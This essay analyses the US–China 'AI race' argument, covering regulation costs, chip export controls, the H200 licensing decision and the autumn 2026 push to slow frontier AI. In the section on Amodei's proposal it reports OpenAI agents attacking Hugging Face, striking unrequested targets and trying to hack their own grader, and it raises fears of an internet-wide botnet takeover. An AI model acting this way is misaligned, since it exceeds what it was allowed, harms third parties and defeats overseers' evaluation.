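Some opponents of regulation propose alternatives to it. David Sacks wants to rely on product liability, so that AI companies pay for the harm they cause but don't need approval beforehand (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Companies can then move fast when they are confident that a product is safe. But they have to guess what a court will decide years later, and Abiri thinks uncertainty about liability can paralyse a company more than a clear rule would. Lawsuits also can't do much about a disaster that the company could never pay for.

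### Does a given rule slow a country down?

Some safety rules mainly add to companies' costs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the American advantage in computing power, roughly tenfold and growing, is far too large for safety rules to cancel. If a rule added 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, American companies with the same budget could still train with about 9.8 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, instead of 10 times.

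Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. He thought a shortage of chips and capital was holding Chinese companies back. He said the United States would have a decisive advantage if the race depended only on computing power.

Other rules mainly cause delays, which computing power does less to offset. If companies had to wait nine months for officials to approve each new model before using it, the lead that Sacks described would be gone however many chips they had. A warning about "regulation" in general obscures the difference between a requirement to publish a safety plan, which takes some staff time, and a licensing system with a long queue, which could be as damaging as its opponents fear.

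Some evidence comes from other industries. A 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen and three other economists found that the European Union's data protection law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and cut the number of new ones by about half. This is the sort of harm that opponents of AI rules have in mind. But many app makers are tiny, while laws such as SB 53 mostly affect a few very rich companies. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri cites, found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

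There is less evidence from AI itself. From 2023, Chinese companies had to file details of their algorithms and pass security assessments, and they narrowed the gap with American companies over the same period. American companies, most of them Californian, still had the best models at the end of 2026, when California's SB 53 had been in force for almost a year. These facts make it hard to believe that every safety rule would give the other country the lead. They do not prove that the rules were harmless, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without them.

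A better estimate of the delay would count only the work a bill adds. The leading developers already tested their models for dangerous abilities before SB 1047 existed, so the bill would have slowed them only by what it required beyond those tests. A developer could measure that work in weeks and publish the figure. Lawmakers could then compare it with a US lead of six to nine months, which they can't do with a warning that a bill would let China take the lead.

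## Chip exports and the charge that the government is losing the race, 2022–2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began limiting which AI chips American companies could sell to China. Since then each party has accused the other of losing the AI race. In January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that Biden's AI order had held American companies back. That December, Democrats and some Republicans said that Trump was helping China by letting Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell better chips there. Lewis would call both charges criticism of those in office, and Kennedy attacked Eisenhower over missiles in much the same way.

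Companies have also used talk of the race against one another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both want America to win, but Huang wants to sell chips to China and Amodei wants the government to block those sales.

### What the controls cover

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, which takes an enormous number of calculations. AI chips can do many of them at once. These chips are very hard to make, and only a few companies can make them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

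In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei explained why the number of chips matters. In his illustration, a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If someone finds a way to train twice as efficiently, the 40 per cent model costs only $5 million. But companies usually spend the saving on a better model, so they keep wanting more chips. A government can therefore hope to limit a rival's models by limiting its chips.

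Exporters need a licence to send the most powerful chips to China, and until January 2026 the Commerce Department refused applications by default. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the policy to a handful of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on Schmidt's commission. ChatGPT came out a month after the first controls, and Biden's advisers grew more worried that whichever country built AGI first would dominate permanently.

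Nvidia responded to the controls by designing weaker chips for China, and the government later restricted some of those as well:

| Nvidia chip | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|
| H100 | No |
| H800, a version of the H100 for China | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20, weaker at training but good at running finished models | Yes, until the government required a licence in April 2025; it relented that summer |
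| H200, an improved H100 | Only from December 2025, with a licence |
| Blackwell, a newer generation | No |

### DeepSeek and Biden's AI order

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order. A week later, American shares lost more than $1 trillion as investors worried that Chinese companies could build good AI cheaply. Trump called R1 "a wake-up call" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Sacks said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order. He argued that Biden had used it to impose rules that "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would impose similar ones.

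The Republican platform had already promised in July 2024 to revoke the order, so R1 cannot have been the reason for revoking it. R1 was also poor evidence that the order had done damage. The main requirement for AI companies was that developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training and safety tests. Sacks himself compared R1 to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier, while the order was in force. And China did have rules of its own, as Meyer pointed out.

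Sacks told Fox News that the Chinese were "hot on our heels" and put the American lead at three to six months, according to *There is a 'wake-up call' for US to be the leader* in the Starkville Daily News. This was a fair warning about China, but using it to criticize Biden required separate evidence.

R1 also started an argument about chips. Two days after Sacks's remarks, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding China up, because its engineers were learning to use scarce chips more efficiently. Amodei disagreed, estimating that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. V3, the earlier DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, was also somewhat worse than the best American models, a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. On these figures, it would have been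 normal for V3 to cost one eighth of what an American company had paid to train a model a year earlier, with or without a chip shortage.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent, and that they might need another year or two to take full effect. If so, R1 came too early to be good evidence for either side.

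### Two ways to win

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had them too, he thought it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead in everything. If it didn't, he thought the United States and its allies would lead for at least a while and might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, and he also wanted to ban exports of the H20 chip.

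Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology, has argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to make its own. Huang says export controls have already given China that reason. In AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025), he says the controls gave Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

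Much of the disagreement is about how soon AGI will arrive. Amodei's policy makes most sense if AGI is close, because a country then needs to hold its rival back for only a few years. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If he is right, the contest could last for decades, and a policy that left China with a stronger chip industry in ten years would do the US more harm than good.

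Both companies' arguments suit their business. In May 2025, Nvidia put its share of China's AI chip market at 50 per cent, down from nearly 95 per cent at the start of Biden's term. Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that Nvidia wrote down its unsold chips by $5.5 billion when the government restricted the H20. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* that by June 2025 the company no longer counted on any sales there.

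Anthropic sells access to its models, so it gains if Chinese developers are short of chips, and it has no chip sales to lose. AI chips are also scarce, so an American company can buy some of those that Nvidia can't send to China. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, yet it belongs to a trade group that lobbied against a bill on chip smuggling. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Anthropic as the notable exception among the big AI companies.

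Sacks's interest is harder to identify. Transformer describes him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI. These companies buy AI chips and compete with Chinese companies, so his investments do not obviously favour selling chips to China.

### The H200 decision

On 4 December 2025 Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced a bill to write the Trump administration's limits on chip sales into law. It would have stopped the Commerce Department from licensing chips more powerful than those limits allowed for at least 30 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). In his office's *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), Ricketts said that the United States led the AI race largely because it had the most computing power.

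Four days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Democrats immediately criticized the decision. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, accused Trump of "selling out America for his own ego and his own gain" (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*). Eight other Democrats said in a joint statement published by MeriTalk that the sales would "squander America's primary advantage in the AI race".

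The administration replied that the H200 was generations behind the latest chips, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported. The Republican-controlled House committee on China compared it with Chinese chips instead. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America'*, the committee said the H200 had 32 per cent more processing power than China's best chip and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, so it could move data in and out of memory faster. Both comparisons can be true, but the committee's is more useful because China would be choosing between the H200 and its own chips.

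In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let it consider each export application on its merits. Sellers had to show that the exports would not use up production capacity that American customers needed, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). At a House hearing that month, lawmakers and witnesses disputed that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned that better chips would help China. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 (Roll Call, 2026) for a bill to give Congress a say over such sales, despite White House opposition. The bill would also have banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight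 of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026).

Schumer had an obvious political reason to attack the decision, but Ricketts and the committee's Republicans were opposing their own president. Ricketts had also argued for limits before Trump loosened them. Partisan advantage is therefore a poor explanation for the Republicans' warnings, though that doesn't prove the warnings right.

Schumer repeated the charge on 23 September 2026, when China's leader, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington. "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," he said. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, answered that Democrats had done nothing while Biden "freely let critical technologies flow overseas", and that Trump had the strictest export controls in modern history.

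Biden had indeed let Nvidia sell some chips to China, but they were weaker than the H200. Desai's boast is hard to reconcile with a decision to license a chip that Biden had restricted. Schumer exaggerated too, because China had received few H200s by then. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Fuller figures came out in November. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,000 H200s and similar chips to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Sellers had asked to ship more than 3.4 million. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that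 so many had gone to such companies, but the figures are for approvals rather than deliveries. A Commerce official said in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Several large Chinese companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending them.

### Ricketts and Huang

Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026 after news of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore. The board reinstated him eleven days later, with Trump's support. American officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she had such ties and never gave her confidential information. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

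The political question was whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of the chips since June 2024, and that the Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China.

Huang appeared before that committee on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by declaring that "losing this race is not an option", and said that the door to China must be "slammed shut" if advanced chips were getting through. Warren accused both Nvidia and the administration, asking how Huang spent years raising profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking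 Committee*).

In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that America "must win the global AI competition". He wanted the world to build its AI on American technology, and American customers to get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. At the hearing he argued that Nvidia should be free to sell older chips abroad where the government allowed it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Katie Britt, a Republican, called his position on sales to China "totally unacceptable".

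Ricketts concentrated on smuggling. He said that in May 2025 Huang had claimed there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and that Huang had also personally told members of the committee that smuggling was not an issue. Huang now accepted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that the company had found no evidence against Megaspeed. Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say."

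Ricketts then accused Huang of endangering a goal he said they shared, the worldwide spread of American AI technology (Bahney, 2026, *GOP Senator Flat Out Tells Jensen Huang ‘I Don’t Believe a Word’*). So one of the Senate's leading opponents of chip sales to China agrees with Nvidia about spreading American technology elsewhere. Mark Warner, a Democrat, had taken a similar position a year earlier. He agreed with Nvidia that the contest would depend on whose technology the world adopted, but still condemned Trump's export policy as haphazard (Office of Senator Warner, 2025, *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*).

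Ricketts and Huang mostly disagreed about facts that an investigation could settle, such as what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed and when. Talk of the race made the dispute more consequential but did not help determine who was telling the truth.

### Chinese chips, smuggling and models

Huang's best evidence that the controls backfired is Nvidia's shrinking share of the Chinese market, but that share would probably have fallen even if Chinese chips were much worse, because the controls kept Nvidia from selling its best chips there. A letter from Rep. Amo's office cites a forecast that China will not make a chip with the H200's processing power until 2028.

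Less powerful chips can still be useful in large numbers. According to the House committee, 132 of China's best chips would have the raw processing power of 100 H200s, though connecting more chips wastes some of that power. Whether China can do without Nvidia therefore depends heavily on how many chips its factories can produce. Ricketts argued in 2025 that they could not make chips of the quality or in the quantity China needed.

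Sacks's hope of keeping China dependent on American chips looks weak. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before Biden's controls, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency lawyer, called the idea "a delusion" in Michael West Media's *Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns*, because China would keep developing its own industry whatever it could buy. Allowing sales again is unlikely to stop that work, even if the controls sped it up, as Huang says.

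Smuggling is a bigger problem for Amodei's side. He argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or move a million chips. The Center for a New American Security estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, a range Amo's office cites. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was trivial or undid much of the policy. Megaspeed's purchases alone came to nearly half of Amodei's $10 billion figure, although investigators have not established that any of those chips went to China.

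Chinese developers can also rent time on American chips in countries such as Malaysia without importing any. Huang told the committee that he couldn't easily know who the final users were, because they were not his customers. One of the bills before Congress would require location tracking, which could reveal that a chip had moved to China but not who was using it over the internet.

The quality of Chinese models doesn't settle the argument over export controls. In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek's V3 close to American models seven to ten months older, while in December 2026 Raschka found a gap of three months. That looks bad for the controls, but Sacks's estimates of the gap grew from three to six months in January 2025 to six to nine in June 2026. The methods differ too much to show a trend. According to Meyer, DeepSeek has said that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck, which suggests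 that China would have done better without the controls but doesn't show by how much.

The evidence supports restricting chip sales to China more than it supports selling chips to keep China dependent. The evidence for Amodei's larger claim, that controls can determine whether China gets powerful AI at all, is much weaker, since Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite the controls.

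### How much the word "race" decides

Nobody at the December hearing defended selling China the best American chips, and even Huang put American customers first. No one argued for free trade in AI chips, which suggests that people in Washington don't see them as an ordinary export.

The word is much less helpful for the H200. Suppose American companies have computing power equal to 10 million H200s and Chinese companies have the equivalent of 1 million. If the Chinese companies received all 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved, the American advantage would fall from 10 to 1 to about 5 to 1. If they received all 3.4 million that sellers applied for, it would fall to little more than 2 to 1.

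Someone who expects AGI within two years could reasonably refuse both sales. Someone who expects a long commercial contest might accept the smaller one for the revenue, provided the sales slowed China's own chipmakers. Both could want America to win the race. The Trump administration restricted H20 exports in April 2025, allowed them again that summer and approved exports of the much stronger H200 in December. It said throughout that it was trying to win.

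## The call for an AI slowdown and the reply from Washington, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him. President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". Like Trump, Amodei wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and he thought American companies should slow down only as far as their lead allowed. By early December six companies had promised to hire outside auditors and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, but the United States and China had no agreement to slow AI development.

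### From a resignation to a proposal

The campaign began with AI companies' own employees. In July, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 had signed. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that the signatories wanted these tools first because companies and governments that don't trust one another need a way to prove they are keeping a promise to slow down.

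On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reproduces his first post on X, which had 172 million views within nine days. Coxon described a race between American companies rather than between countries. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

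Some of his former colleagues agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, though this figure is only a guess. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon gave up his job to speak out and Hubinger was criticising his own employer, so both were probably sincere.

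Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

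He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to check that everyone complies.

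Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He did not want companies to stop training models. The second step needed the government's help, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on, and a promise by several companies to improve their products more slowly looks much like a cartel. According to Stanciuc, Amodei asked Washington for a waiver.

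Altman answered the same day. In a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk and Hassabis also agreed within hours, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft followed.

### What Amodei proposed about China

Amodei wrote that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies had over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If the companies slowed by more than that, he expected projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead and take the risks that the American companies were trying to avoid. He thought that even if nothing went wrong, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

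He therefore wanted to lengthen the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists his requests about hardware: no sales to China of powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and action against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) also lists tighter security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

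Amodei had already asked for strict chip controls in January 2025, when he was not proposing a slowdown. His new reason for the controls does support them, even though giving a new reason for an old demand looks suspicious. A country with a longer lead can slow down more without losing it.

The claims about China itself had less support. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. A better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories and engineers. Bauschard also says Amodei contradicted himself by fearing that advanced AI could escape human control while assuming that it would remain an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. But Amodei did allow that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI, so the contradiction is smaller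 than Bauschard suggests.

A more serious problem is that a long American lead could alarm Beijing. In a 2025 report that Bauschard cites, FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. This is the security dilemma again, since a lead that gives American companies time to be careful could also make China hurry.

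### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Reporters asked Trump about the proposal in Ireland on 13 September. He said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to stay ahead. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen". The Associated Press reported that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. It is hard to see how it would help with the risk that worried Amodei most, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company and the United States was already ahead.

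House Speaker Mike Johnson was more accommodating in television interviews that day. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and one big meeting with industry leaders, but he saw no need for panic and would not risk losing "our edge" over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action to slow AI development, but neither man said what Congress should do.

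David Sacks, now co-chairman of a White House advisory council, told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anthropic had already answered this argument before the essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports the company's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. That is a fair reply to a demand that one company stop, but a weaker one to Sacks's suggestion that they all agree to stop, although competition law might have prevented such an agreement.

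On 14 September Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that talk of AI taking over was "a hoax". He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. Yet in June his government had banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity protections. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because no law on AI safety existed. Trump's officials evidently didn't believe that even a short delay would lose the race.

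The Chinese government also rejected the proposal. Amodei is a company's chief executive, but the commerce ministry treated his blog post as American policy, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering". The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, interviewed three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while proposing restrictions to hold China back.

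Xiang had a point, because the essay combined a slowdown with chip restrictions. Trump could tell Americans that slowing down would help China, and Chinese officials could tell their public that the essay was a plan to contain China. Beijing might have refused anyway. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought its reaction reflected the rivalry at the time and could change once Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. The warning about human survival that the party journal *Qiushi* published two months later suggests he may be right.

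Coxon, who wanted something simpler than Amodei did, hoped that Chinese researchers working on the same problems would reach the same conclusion, so that both countries could slow down together. He told interviewers that otherwise a slowdown among American companies might only replace their race with an equally dangerous one against China.

### What had changed since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had helped organise the letter on autonomous weapons eight years earlier, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Eric Schmidt opposed the pause because he thought it would benefit China. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

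Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter made little sense. He wrote that the question was always what developers would do with the extra time, and that the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, including agents that cheated and attacked other companies' computers.

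The bigger change was in who used the argument about China. In 2023 people outside the leading companies asked for restraint, and the companies and their allies could reply that China would not wait. In 2026 President Trump gave that reply when the companies themselves asked for restraint. OpenAI had cited China in support of every proposal it sent to the White House in March 2025, and eighteen months later Trump was using the same argument against Altman.

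### Would slowing American companies hand China the lead?

The argument that it would starts from how small the American lead is. Amodei wrote in November that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and Raschka's comparison of models on the market put the lead at only three months. If the Americans slow down and the Chinese don't, the gap closes. The world then gets the same dangerous systems a little later, from companies that American law can't reach. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) supports a slowdown but also thinks that one country can't make it work alone.

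These arguments assume that Chinese companies would keep up their speed if American companies slowed down, but some Chinese progress depends on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. The clearest example is distillation, which trains a model on the answers of another model and so can't start until that other model exists. Chinese developers also learn from American products which methods are worth trying. The essay *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States, as the only country able to produce a frontier model, could pace AI progress by itself.

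Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and cut their speed in half. The table shows how long they would stay ahead, and how much the slowdown would have delayed their AI progress by the time they lost the lead.

| Speed of Chinese companies | Months until China draws level | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 9 months |
| Falls by a quarter | 36 | 18 months |
| Falls by half | Never | No limit |

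In the first row, the Americans make nine months of progress in 18 months while the Chinese make 18, which uses up the whole lead. The delay therefore equals the original lead. If Chinese companies slow down by a quarter, the lead shrinks half as fast, so the delay can be twice as long.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Chinese companies probably wouldn't slow down by half, because they do a good deal of original research and are short of chips, which an American slowdown wouldn't change. They have less to copy as the American lead shrinks, and a company that has drawn level gains nothing from distilling an American model. Dependence on American models therefore can't by itself guarantee that the Americans stay ahead, but it should make overtaking them slower and harder than catching up.

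The first row also shows a problem in Amodei's plan. He wanted an extra year or two, but by his own figures the lead was at most about a year. Unless China's speed changed, American companies couldn't take two extra years without falling behind, and he had ruled out falling behind. He therefore needed a longer lead, a matching slowdown in China, or an agreement with Beijing.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei's second essay makes this problem worse. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, not one or two, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have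 the United States resume research, but go as slowly as it could without losing.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. That refusal would be an obstacle to Amodei's plan, under which China would accept limits while the United States withheld its chips and stayed ahead. Salib also argues that Washington must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal. Each side would need to verify that the other was complying, but Singer says the science of verification is so young that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

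An American slowdown would probably shrink the United States' lead, and a long one could eliminate it. That is a good argument against a long slowdown by one country. Trump used it to oppose slowing down at all, but it is a poor argument for that position because a delay shorter than the lead would leave the United States ahead.

### From the Trump–Xi meeting to the training delay

Xi Jinping visited Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the two governments to start talking explicitly about how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. The visit produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development. On 1 December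 Lifland was still calling for a negotiated slowdown.

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leading companies. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord also supported steps similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed, so Trump accepted something close to the first of Amodei's three steps. That step lets outsiders see what the companies are doing but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

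On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. He again rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime.

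Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

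Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of the lead Amodei claimed over China. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, since Anthropic was still running smaller experiments and its American rivals hadn't stopped. If that estimate is right, the delay barely helped China or slowed AI down. The security work may matter more, because a Chinese spy who stole the weights of Anthropic's best model could quickly wipe out its lead. A company that stops to protect its weights may therefore end up further ahead.

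Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day, which The Next Web described in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026). The companies would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

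A limit like this requires a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, and a better model has a lower score. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" and offered to collaborate. But he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Both companies wanted to slow down, but they had not yet agreed on how to measure progress. Agreement with a Chinese company would be even harder, because it would have less reason to trust the figures.

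### Who gains from restraint?

Critics in both countries thought Anthropic was protecting itself. Sacks said that Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies shape to keep out competitors. He added that the companies feared lawsuits if their AI made a damaging cyberattack possible. Trent (*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026) wrote that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the proposed restrictions would hurt Chinese open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's.

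Trump made nearly the opposite point, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strong rules would ruin these companies, the companies can't have wanted those rules for profit. But leading companies have backed rules that hurt their rivals more. In 2009 Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, supported a tobacco law that competitors nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

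Anthropic's position made the charge plausible. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that in September the company was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down together, the leader would keep its lead and all of them could spend less on computing. Karpf also notes that Amodei was worried enough to ask the whole industry to slow down but did not delay the share sale.

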